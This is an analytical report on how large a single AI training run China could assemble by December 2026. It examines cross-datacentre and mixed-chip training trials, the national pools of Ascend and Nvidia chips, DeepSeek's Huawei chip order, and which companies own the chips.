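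Pluralis-8B is a better test of efficiency because its developer, Pluralis Research, had a central run to compare it with. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left the run over 40 days. The resulting model was slightly worse than the centrally trained one. Together the machines processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a combined rated capacity of about 40,000 trillion operations per second, equal to that of 41 H100s at 16 bits.

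Pluralis also split the model's layers among the participants, so no machine had to hold a complete copy. Basic DiLoCo requires each site to hold all the parameters. For a model of LongCat's size, each site would need at least 300 to 400 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

All these runs are small next to LongCat-2.0's 1.0e25 FLOP. By the usual rule, Pluralis-8B took 2.6e22 FLOP and INTELLECT-1 took 6e22. If Covenant-72B trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did, it took about 4.3e23, or 4% of LongCat's total. But the developers had to use home and office internet connections, and a company with dedicated fibre between its campuses would face a much easier problem. The runs show that the method works for models with tens of billions of parameters, but not how much quality a trillion-parameter model would lose.

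### Trials by China's telecom operators

Before the test facility existed, the American industry analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on X in September 2024 that China had trained a single generative model across multiple data centres and several kinds of chip. He had heard this second-hand and did not name the developer or say how many chips were used, so the claim is only of historical interest.

Chinese telecom operators have since published firmer results. The largest trials with a stated chip count come from China Telecom, which used 1,024 GPUs.

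| Trial | Chips | Length of link | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Mountain Laboratories and partner | 24 | 2,000 km | 89 to 98% |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 1,024 | 120 km | about 97% |
| China Telecom | 1,024 | 500 km | 97 to 99% |

In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the 120-kilometre trial, which joined two data centres. To control the traffic inside each centre, they changed the order in which chips combine their updates. They also adjusted the traffic from individual servers and gave critical packets priority. With these measures, the long link reduced performance by 3%, less than with the unmodified methods they tested.

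In the 500-kilometre trial, China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model over a loop of fibre between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The two places are less than 100 kilometres apart, so the loop simulated a longer distance. The GPUs' network connections totalled 102.4 Tbit/s, but the link between the sites carried only 3.2 Tbit/s, 1/32 as much. If the link failed, the network could switch to another route within 50 milliseconds. The result comes from a company announcement, so it is weaker evidence than the published paper, though the two agree closely.

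A rough calculation shows why the loss was so small and why it would not stay small in a bigger run. A full set of updates for 177 billion parameters is 354 gigabytes, which a 3.2 Tbit/s link carries in 0.9 seconds. If all the parameters are active, each step uses 4 million tokens and each GPU does 120 trillion useful operations per second, a step on 1,024 GPUs takes about 35 seconds. The transfer adds less than 3% to that, even if no computation overlaps with it. With 100,000 of the same GPUs and the same batch, the computation would take about a third of a second, but the transfer would still take 0.9 seconds.

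周 and colleagues mention a joint trial over 1,500 kilometres by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom, but complain that Chinese groups announce many such results and disclose few details. Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory have continued this work with a national computing laboratory. Their paper, *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presents an asynchronous system designed for clusters of different kinds, which don't all have to keep the same pace.

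Work on training across distant sites also takes place outside China. NVIDIA added training across several data centres to version 25.02 of its NeMo software, for developers whose runs outgrow the power, cooling or space at one site.

### Two large neighbours

Bayin and Horinger are the obvious pair to connect because they are about 100 kilometres apart, closer than the sites in the published China Telecom trial, and both appear to use chips from Huawei's Ascend 910 generation. Together they have about 204,000 H100e, two thirds more than Bayin alone.

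At LongCat's speed per H100e, the two campuses would process about 140 million tokens per second. With a batch of 500 million tokens, each step would take 3.6 seconds. Sending a LongCat-sized set of updates in that time requires about 7 Tbit/s, or nine optical channels of 800 Gbit/s each. China Telecom's 3.2 Tbit/s link had the capacity of four such channels. A single pair of fibres can carry dozens, so an operator could build the required connection with existing equipment.

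Failures would be harder to deal with. The two campuses together have about 275,000 accelerators, and at Llama 3's failure rate a fully synchronous run would stop every 11 minutes. The developer might therefore prefer to merge the two copies of the model only every few hundred steps, even if bandwidth were plentiful. With only two copies, the loss of quality should be small.

If the connection reduces training speed by 3%, as in the China Telecom trial, the pair would supply 4.6e26 FLOP in 90 days under the usual assumptions, compared with 2.8e26 for Bayin alone. At the 20% utilisation that LongCat achieved, the pair would supply 3.0e26 FLOP. If Horinger's Building 2 and Bayin's fifth building both open by the end of December, the two sites' combined capacity would rise to about 258,000 H100e, a tenth of the stock inside China.

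This assumes that one developer could use both campuses, although Bayin's likely user is ByteDance and Horinger belongs to Huawei. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, the third large site in the region, would add only 32,000 H100e, and its chips are of a different make.

### Hundreds of small sites

Small sites need almost as much bandwidth as large ones, because each site has to exchange updates for the whole model regardless of how many chips it has. In the common method of combining updates around a ring, each site sends one full set of updates when there are two sites and nearly two full sets when there are 200. A link that is a minor expense for a campus with 100,000 H100e can be a major one for a site with 5,000.

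Two hundred such sites, with a million H100e in total, would take 0.7 seconds to process a batch of 500 million tokens when training a model of LongCat's size. If they combined their updates after every step, each site would need a link of about 70 Tbit/s. If they merged every 500 steps instead, each site would train for about six minutes and then send 6.4 terabytes of updates. That would take 8.5 minutes at 100 Gbit/s, so the chips would be idle more than half the time. Rounding the updates to 4 bits would cut the transfer to about two minutes.

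So low-communication training could cut the traffic to a level that good commercial links can handle, but the learning problem would remain. Each round would use 250 billion tokens, so LongCat's 35 trillion tokens would allow only 140 merges. Between merges, 200 copies of the model would drift apart as each learned from its own small batches. Merging more often would reduce the drift but increase the traffic again. Pluralis-8B, the only run in the table above reported to have hundreds of participants, had the compute of about 41 H100s.

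周 and colleagues, who designed China's pooling technology, don't expect developers to use it this way. They write that companies training large general models prefer matching hardware in the same city and would use three sites at most, to limit complexity. They built their system for businesses that want to refine an existing model on a few dozen chips for a few days, and for a national network that can put idle chips to use. A generous estimate of the largest possible run in December 2026 can therefore include two or three big neighbouring campuses, but no published evidence justifies adding hundreds of small ones.

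## Training one model on mixed chips

Alibaba's Zhangbei campus is close enough to Bayin and Horinger to join them in a training run, but it probably holds Nvidia H20s, while the other two hold Huawei Ascends. ChinaTalk's count adds up chips from twelve makers as if they were interchangeable. Meituan avoided the problem by training LongCat-2.0 on one kind of chip. Researchers have trained models on mixtures of chips, but the largest trial in the work discussed here used just over 1,000 chips.

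### Equal shares and matched shares

In a synchronous run, the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. Suppose one chip processes 4 texts per second, another processes 2, and each step covers a batch of 120 texts.

| Division of the batch | Fast chip | Slow chip | Length of step | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chip alone | 120 texts, 30 s | – | 30 s | 4 |
| Equal shares | 60 texts, 15 s | 60 texts, 30 s | 30 s | 4 |
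| Shares matched to speed | 80 texts, 20 s | 40 texts, 20 s | 20 s | 6 |

If one chip is twice as fast as another and both get equal shares of the work, the fast chip is idle for half of every step, and the pair is no faster than the fast chip alone. With a larger gap in speed, the pair is slower than the fast chip alone. By ChinaTalk's ratings, a 910C is about 2.3 times as fast as a 910B, so a pair with equal shares would run about 12% slower than the 910C alone.

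*Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of dividing work by speed on a cluster of four H100s and four A100s. Of every 24 texts, the faster groups of chips process 16 and the slower groups process 8. A developer can also give the faster chips more of the model's layers.

Uneven shares complicate the exchange of updates. The combined update has to give each text equal weight, so the update from a group that processed more texts must count for more. If two groups cut the model's layers into different numbers of pieces, they also have to rearrange their updates before combining them.

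### Libraries, kernels and number formats

Chips exchange updates through a communication library, and each large maker writes its own. Nvidia's works only between Nvidia chips, and AMD's only between AMD chips. According to *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one library for all of them is hard to write because the makers' libraries run partly on the chips, in code written for that hardware, and some makers don't let outsiders program their chips at that level.

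General-purpose libraries such as Gloo can connect different makes of chip, but they send all data through the memory of the servers' CPUs. In one measurement by Wang and colleagues, this extra copying took 3.8 times as long as copying within the AI chips' own memory.

HetCCL avoids both problems by dividing the job:

1. The chips of each make add up their updates among themselves, using their maker's library.
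2. The groups exchange these partial sums directly between the chips' memories. The servers' processors direct the transfer, but the data doesn't pass through them.
3. Each group adds in the sums it received, again with its own library.

Each program has to run on only one make of chip. The method moved data 17 to 19 times as fast as the Gloo communication library, but when it added up updates from different makers' chips, it reached at most about 71% of the speed of the slower maker's own library.

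How much this matters depends on where in the model the makes meet. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, Kumar and colleagues give the following traffic per training step:

| What the chips divide among themselves | Exchanges per step | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation within a layer | 350 | 67 kilobytes |
| The layers (pipeline) | 8 | 67 kilobytes |
| The batch | 2 | 4.4 gigabytes |

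Chips of different types are easiest to mix at the boundary between two pipeline stages, because the messages there are few and small, and one chip sends them to another without summing values across chips.

Number formats are another obstacle. An H800 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Huawei's 910 chips have no published speed for that format. A run that combined H800s with 910Cs would probably use 16-bit numbers throughout, so the H800s would lose most of the benefit of their faster 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newest chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, according to ChinaTalk.

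Even when they use the same number format, two makes of chip may add numbers in different orders and round them differently. These small differences don't necessarily harm the model, but they make faults harder to find. Meituan's method of repeating a suspicious calculation on another chip works only between chips that normally give identical results. Developers also need a separate set of kernels for each make.

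### MemX and unequal memory

Work can be divided according to each chip's speed only if each chip's share fits in its memory, and a faster chip may have less memory. Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemX*, divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, between chips from two makers. Chip X was rated at about 300 trillion operations per second and had 32 gigabytes of memory, while chip Y was rated at 256 trillion and had 64 gigabytes. They don't name the makers, but they give the same ratings elsewhere for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B.

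| Basis for dividing the layers | Layers on X | Layers on Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (1.17 to 1) | 17 | 15 | not reported |
| Effective training speed (about 1.9 to 1) | 21 | 11 | X ran out of memory |
| Memory | 8 | 24 | ran, with X often idle |

Meng and colleagues report that X trained about 1.9 times as fast as Y because it had better kernels and more mature software. X had half of Y's memory, so according to the specification sheets it should have held 11 of the 32 layers. It could hold only 8, because the same work took up different amounts of memory under the two makers' software.

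The 8-to-24 division ran at 55 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 70 trillion for X alone and 86 trillion for Y alone. Meng and colleagues compare the 55 with the sum of the other two, 156, and conclude that the mix wasted 65% of the available speed. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 55 looks like an average per chip, a unit they use elsewhere in the paper. If Y works constantly at 86 and X waits 59% of the time, as they calculate, the average is 57, close to the reported 55. An average of 55 would put the pair's total at about 110, a loss of about 30%. On this reading, the pair ran 28% faster than Y alone.

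The ratio of 1.9 to 1 also conflicts with the chips' separate speeds, because X was slower than Y when each ran alone. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it shows that a developer has to measure each chip on the actual model, because the specification sheets predict neither its speed nor its memory use.

MemX is a planning program that looks for a fast way to divide the work while balancing memory use. It can limit the recalculation of intermediate results to chips that are short of memory, while chips with more memory store theirs. In one test, the variant MemX chose reduced peak memory by 7.6% and typically lengthened each step by 8.5%.

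Meng and colleagues tested MemX's predictions on 20 GPUs, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The cluster had four Nvidia A100s with a relative speed of 128, eight chips from an unnamed maker at 99, and eight from another unnamed maker at 46. Giving every chip an equal share of the work would have reduced them all to the speed of the slowest, for a total of 920 out of a possible 1,672. Leaving out the eight slowest chips would have given 1,188, even with equal shares among the rest.

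MemX predicted the length of a training step with an average error of 12%, compared with 15% for the next-best planner. It searched 31,240 possible layouts in under 27 seconds, which would take an older method about 17 days.

These gains are in planning, not training speed. Meng and colleagues compared the planners' recommended layouts in real runs only on a cluster of six older Nvidia GPUs, with a small six-layer model. Two of the older planners also identified the fastest layout there. The layout MemX recommended was 9% slower but used memory more evenly. The results for 40 and 60 GPUs come from simulations.

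### Trials on 16 to 1,000 chips

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the best result for mixed training in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*. They connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs and put each make of chip in its own pipeline stage. For LLaMA-8B, the Nvidia chips handled 17 layers and the AMD chips 15. The mixed system reached 98.2% of the throughput of the Nvidia server alone on LLaMA-8B and 94.4% on Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model. These figures must be per chip, because the mixed system had twice as many chips as the Nvidia server.

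It was an easy case because the two makes were almost equally fast. The AMD server alone was only 0.9% slower than the mix on the first model and 2.3% slower on the second. Compared with the average of the two separate servers, mixing reduced speed by about 0.5% and 1.8%. Over 500 steps, the model's error fell as it did on uniform hardware. But training often hung during development, and Hu and colleagues warn that dividing the layers badly can make the mix slower than the slower server alone.

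Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on up to eight servers (about 64 chips), half with Nvidia A800s and half with another make. Four mixed servers had 56% more throughput than two Nvidia servers, and eight had up to 51% more than four. Quadrupling the number of servers therefore multiplied throughput by at most about 2.4. A model this small would lose some efficiency even on identical chips, so mixing may not account for all of the shortfall.

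Chips from a single maker avoid the problem of separate libraries. In *Poseidon*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) combined three variants of Huawei's Atlas A2, rated at 376, 313 and 280 trillion operations per second. The slowest had 32 gigabytes of memory and the others had 64. These speeds are within the range of published ratings for the Ascend 910B, so the three are probably versions of that chip.

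Like MemX, Poseidon is a planner. Its largest measured throughput test used 56 Ascends to train Mixtral 8x7B, and a simulation covered 288. On a 40-GPU mix of Nvidia chips, Poseidon's plan was up to 2.76 times as fast as a rival planner's. Both plans used the same chips, so the result shows how much a worse plan can slow training, but not how a mixed cluster compares with a uniform one.

Chen and colleagues also found that the middle pipeline stages should get the most layers, rather than every stage getting the same amount of calculation time. The early stages have to store intermediate results for more batches at once, and the last stages wait longest for their first batch. Checking every possible plan for 48 chips would take over 5,000 years, but Poseidon found a plan for the 288 simulated chips in 76 seconds, so the number of possible plans probably doesn't prevent larger mixed runs.

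*H2* (2025) describes a trial of a 100-billion-parameter model on over 1,000 chips of different designs. It reports a "superlinear" speedup, which normally means that the mix was faster than the combined speed of its parts running separately. This can happen if some chips have too little memory to work well alone and do better when other chips take part of the model. Because the speedup is measured against uniform clusters, it depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned those clusters.

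| Work | Chips in the largest measured test | Chips combined | LongCat-2.0's cluster was larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 16 | Nvidia and AMD | 3,100 |
| Meng and colleagues | 20 | Nvidia and two other makes | 2,500 |
| Chen and colleagues | 56 | three Ascend variants | 900 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 64 | Nvidia and one other make | 800 |
| *H2* | over 1,000 | several designs | under 50 |

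The small trials provide almost no evidence about failures, because at the failure rate in Llama 3's training, a run on 64 chips would stop only about once a month. HetCCL adds no failure handling of its own. The operator of a large mixed cluster would also need to keep spare machines of every type or divide the work again whenever one type ran short.

Adding Zhangbei to a run on Bayin and Horinger would raise their combined H100e by about 16%. If mixing chips slowed the whole run by more than about 14%, the developer would do better without Zhangbei. The AMD-Nvidia trial lost far less than that, but the MemX example lost about twice as much. Merging the campuses' copies of the model less often would reduce the risk of such a slowdown, because each campus could then train with its own software.

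### The largest pool of one chip type

If a run has to use a single type of chip, the largest stock in China is the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. They come to about 499,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the 1.8 million H100e in the country.

| Chip | Number in China | H100e | Share of the stock in China | Chips needed to match LongCat-2.0's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 27% | 22,000 |
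| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12% | 114,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 11% | 50,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% | 17,000 |

The H20 pool has the most chips but is poorly suited to a large run. Matching the rated compute of LongCat's cluster would take about 114,000 H20s, and at Llama 3's interruption rate the run would stop 54 times a day. The H800 pool is the smallest of the four, but its chips are the easiest to use for training. About 17,000 H800s would match that compute, with eight interruptions a day at the same rate.

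Under the usual assumptions, all the 910Cs together would supply 1.1e27 FLOP in 90 days. If each does only 60% of an H100's work, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the pool shrinks to 390,000 H100e, or 23% of a stock that shrinks by the same amount. Without that reduction, adding the 430,000 chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year would expand the pool to about 830,000 H100e, almost a third of December's stock of 2.6 million.

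Smuggled Nvidia Blackwells could form a pool nearly as large as the 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, more than all the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, but it covers several Nvidia models. If about 100,000 H100e of that total dates from 2024 and half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Blackwells would provide roughly 400,000 H100e. The estimate is so uncertain that they could even provide more H100e than the 910Cs.

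Limiting a run to one chip type may also be too strict for Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the 910B and 910C use the same dies. Each of the 910C's two dies is worth about 0.38 H100e, compared with 0.34 for a 910B. If a developer treated every die as a separate accelerator, as Meituan may have done, even giving each one an equal share of the work would waste less than a tenth of the total computing power. Together, the two types provide about 700,000 H100e, or 39% of the stock in China. However, the variants in the Poseidon trial show that 910Bs are not all alike, and nobody has published a run combining the two types at close to this scale.

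The Ascend 950 series is less similar to the 910C. Epoch AI reports that its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's. The 950PR and 950DT share a compute die but have different memory. As Huawei moves production to the 950 series, much of its new output will therefore add to a separate pool rather than to the pool of 910Cs.

A large campus often holds one type of chip or a few closely related ones, so mixing chips is a serious problem mainly when a developer links campuses or fills one with whatever chips it can buy.

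### Work for the other chips

A mixed fleet is still useful to a developer, because the final pre-training run is only part of the work of building a model. Much of the rest involves running models rather than training them, and can be split into jobs that don't have to run at the same speed.

In reinforcement learning, a later training stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem. A program or another model scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the training chips adjust the model to make the successful ones more likely. The rollouts can run on chips of a different make from the training chips. These chips need a fresh copy of the model periodically and send back mostly text. For a model of LongCat-2.0's size, a 100 Gbit/s link could deliver each copy in about four minutes. A billion tokens of text take up only about 4 gigabytes.

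The H20 is well suited to this work. The main technical drawback is that the two makes of chip calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, so the training method may have to correct for the mismatch.

Generating training data is similar. A model with 48 billion active parameters needs about 9.6e22 FLOP (2 × 48e9 × 1e12) to generate a trillion tokens, or 1% of the compute that went into LongCat-2.0. Even at 10% utilisation, the H20s at Zhangbei could do that in less than nine hours. Evaluation is even easier to spread across chips, because each test can run on a separate copy of the model.

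Chips from different makers can even share the work of answering a single request. Wang and colleagues used one chip to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. An Nvidia A800 paired with another maker's chip had a third less throughput than two A800s. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the slower chip rather than the connection between the two.

This division of labour can make the final run larger without mixing chips within it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 910Cs and uses half of them for rollouts, data generation and evaluation. If it moves those jobs to H20s, it can use all 100,000 910Cs for pre-training, which doubles the largest possible run.

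## DeepSeek's Huawei chips, service commitments and ownership

Moving side jobs to other chips doesn't free a cluster for training if its owner needs it to answer users, as DeepSeek will with a very large cluster it is planning. According to an investor meeting transcript that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek has about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, considers equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. It wants at least 160,000 more, all Ascend 950DTs, for a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them.

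### Why DeepSeek would serve users on Huawei chips

The 16,000 chips come to about 8,000 H100e if they are from the Ascend 950 series and 12,200 if they are 910Cs. Cunningham estimated that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day when running mostly V4 Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's current models. He estimated that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting the free chat service. If traffic is at the top of its range and capacity at the bottom, the paid services alone would use nearly all of the fleet's capacity.

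CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that a shortage of high-end compute limits how much traffic DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, can handle. DeepSeek expects to cut the model's price when Ascend 950 systems arrive in quantity, which would probably increase traffic.

Huawei's chips are also closer to Nvidia's at serving users than at training. By Cunningham's model, one Nvidia GB300 serves users about as fast as three 950DTs but trains as fast as eight to ten of them. If a developer with one GB300 serving users and three 950DTs training swapped their jobs, the service would run about as well as before and the training would go roughly three times as fast. These ratios come from a model rather than measurements on the same job, but they explain why a developer short of training compute might still put every Huawei chip it can get into serving.

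Once no Nvidia chips are left serving users, no more swaps are possible, and another Huawei chip used for inference adds nothing to the next training run.

DeepSeek may not have many Nvidia chips left to move from serving to training. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that minutes of the investor meeting put its total compute at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes, and it is unclear whether the total includes the Huawei chips. If it does, and the Huawei chips amount to about 10,000 H100e, at most the other half could be moved to training.

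The new cluster's 160,000 chips, at about half an H100e each, would equal about 81,000 H100e, as much as Huawei's Horinger campus in August. This would raise DeepSeek's compute from 20,000 H100e to about 100,000, but its largest possible training run would stay at 20,000 or less.

According to the minutes, Liang also told investors that today's largest models have about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens, as many as LongCat-2.0 used, would take 1.7e26 FLOP, or about 73,000 H100e for 90 days. Based on rated speed, the planned cluster could finish in that time, but based on Cunningham's training ratio, it would take about five months.

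So the barrier is partly DeepSeek's choice. Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as for answering users, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. But Tom's Hardware cites reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek then went back to training on Nvidia chips. Meituan has since completed a much-publicised run on Chinese chips, so DeepSeek might decide differently next time.

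None of this affects a run in December 2026. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Huawei could need more than a year to fill the order. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site, a one-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, could begin operating partially in late 2027 or early 2028.

By then DeepSeek may have other Huawei chips for training. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), citing The Information, says Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of its supply of the Ascend 960DT, a training chip due in early 2027. This second-hand report doesn't give the number of chips. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 960 at twice the 950's speed, or about one H100e.

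### ChinaTalk's estimate of demand

ChinaTalk's companion article, which reached nearly the same 2.8 million H100e as its count of chips, gives one estimate of how much of the national stock is tied up in this way. It starts with the work that Chinese AI systems do.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, if chips ran without pause | sum of all services | 237,000 H100e |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 / 55% in use | 431,000 H100e |
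| Hours available per training chip each year | four months × 80% | 2,336 hours |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million H100e-hours / 2,336 | 128,000 H100e |
| Minimum stock | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 H100e |
| Total stock | 558,000 / 20% in use | 2.8 million H100e |

Operators need more inference chips than the average load requires because traffic peaks during the day and they keep some chips in reserve. On average, 194,000 of the 431,000 H100e would be idle, but a training run couldn't easily use them because they are spread across many services and most would be needed again at the next peak.

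Business customers who build AI models into their own software use the most compute, about 50,000 H100e. Systems that recommend videos and products use about 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take another 45,000, the figure ChinaTalk is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 in total.

The estimate for business customers shows how much depends on one conversion. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. ChinaTalk assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour:

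(200 × 1e12 + 9,000 × 1e10) / (0.8e6 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 41,000 H100e

It then added other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones.

The same conversion gives an implausible result for DeepSeek. The company would need 156,000 to 520,000 H100e to serve three to ten trillion tokens a day through its paid services. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascends could handle this load, and even his estimates for the larger V4-Pro imply at least 13 times as many tokens per H100e-hour as ChinaTalk assumed.

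Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a token. Cunningham includes the prompt and the earlier conversation, which a server can often fetch from storage instead of recalculating. In two hours of live traffic that DeepSeek published in December, 97% of the input came from such a cache, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). The 237,000 figure could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor.

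### The training pool is not a ceiling

ChinaTalk got the figure of 128,000 H100e by assuming a number of training runs and working out how many chips they would take. It didn't observe a pool of that size, so the figure shouldn't be read as a limit on training. One run that used all 128,000 H100e for 90 days would have 2.9e26 FLOP, about the same as a run on the whole Bayin campus.

ChinaTalk based its estimate on DeepSeek's V3 model, whose disclosed run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s. It multiplied this by 1.5 because it suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute. It then assumed that each of five major developers does several runs a year, plus failed attempts and later training stages, and that ten mid-sized developers and five state or military ones do less. Adding image and video models, simulation for self-driving cars and general research brought the total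 to 298 million H100e-hours, or about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure.

Divided equally among the twenty developers, the pool is 6,400 H100e each. Meituan, which isn't one of the five major developers in the estimate, used about 17,000 H100e for LongCat-2.0. Its run took about 14 million H100e-hours, 5% of the assumed national total for a year. Either Meituan was an exception or the assumed runs are too small for 2026. Either way, a developer with access to more chips could exceed its share, so the pool is better read as a guess at how many chips developers used than as a limit on how many one could use.

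### The assumed 20%

The last step, from 558,000 to 2.8 million H100e, has the weakest support. Based on conversations and commonly suggested ranges, ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The step also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that sit idle at night and training chips that sit idle between runs. On average, 237,000 H100e are running inference and 34,000 are running training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total, 271,000, by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's 2.7 million. Reaching 2.7 million would require assuming about 10% instead.

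ChinaTalk's two analysts didn't compare their totals until both had finished, so neither adjusted an estimate to fit the other. But the demand estimate used a percentage that could be chosen freely between 10 and 30%, so it could have matched almost any plausible count and adds little support to the 2.8 million.

The estimate of inference is more useful on its own. If 431,000 H100e served users in April, they took up about 15% of the stock, and most chips were neither serving users nor in the training pool. That share has probably grown since. ChinaTalk modelled growth in inference of 2, 5 and 10 times during 2026:

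| Growth in inference | Chips installed for inference | Share of a December stock of 3.3 to 3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.86 million H100e | about a quarter |
| 5 times | 2.2 million H100e | 60 to 65% |
| 10 times | 4.3 million H100e | more than the whole stock |

The tenfold case is impossible unless chips serve users much more efficiently than in April. Fivefold growth, which ChinaTalk notes is about the recent worldwide rate for tokens, needn't require five times the chips if developers use smaller models and better caches. A quarter to a half of the stock seems a reasonable guess for December, but the share could differ widely between clusters. DeepSeek's planned site would be almost entirely committed to users, while a half-empty local data centre might have most of its chips free.

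### Who holds the chips

A developer can't use spare chips that it has no access to, and there is little public information on who controls China's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks down American holdings by company but counts all Chinese buyers as one group, which held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The sites and deliveries described so far are enough for a partial list.

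| Holder or user | Chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Bayin campus | 123,000 | satellite estimate; user speculative |
| ByteDance | H200s delivered in 2026 | 10,000 | press reports |
| Huawei | Horinger campus | 81,000 | satellite estimate |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei campus | 32,000 | satellite estimate |
| DeepSeek | all chips | 20,000 | unconfirmed minutes |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 cluster | 17,000 | company statements; may be rented |
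| Tencent | H200s delivered in 2026 | 10,000 | press reports |
| Shenzhen | public cluster | 7,600 | press reports |

Together these come to about 300,000 H100e, or 12% of the 2.6 million inside China in December. The big internet companies surely own much more than the table lists. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has made chips totalling about 70,500 H100e, but it is unclear how many of them Alibaba uses itself. The table omits the three state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) and most local computing centres because none of these sources gives their holdings.

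Even data centres in the same city have different owners. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, citing CNN, reports nearly 90 planned data centres in Ulanqab, with the names of Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and VNET on the buildings. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI* reports 109 signed projects and also lists Alibaba, Apple and DeepSeek among the companies with sites or plans there.

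The company that runs a data center may not control the chips in it. VNET runs the Bayin campus, for example, but ByteDance probably uses it. Cloud companies like Alibaba and Tencent own many of their chips but have promised customers part of the time on them. About 50 institutions share Shenzhen's cluster, and one of them could use the whole machine only if the others gave up their bookings.

A company's own businesses also compete for its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites third-party estimates that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about equally between recommender systems and its most advanced AI models. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. ByteDance also runs a cloud business and some of the world's most heavily used recommender systems. If it divided Bayin the way Meta divided its chips, its AI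 developers would have only about 61,000 H100e.

Rivalry doesn't always stop a company with spare chips from renting them to a competitor. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e owned by a direct competitor, SpaceXAI. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for this and part of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer could also rent a rival's chips if the rival were willing.

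In China, few companies with large clusters seem to have that much to spare. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, warned that losing its overseas compute could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year. If either could easily rent an equivalent cluster from a domestic competitor, the American rule would do much less damage.

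In the leaked transcript, as translated by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang says that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models (large general-purpose models), while America has perhaps three, so China's resources are "spread thin". He expects three or four serious competitors to remain. Each would then control more chips, but this consolidation would take years and wouldn't bring the chips onto one campus.

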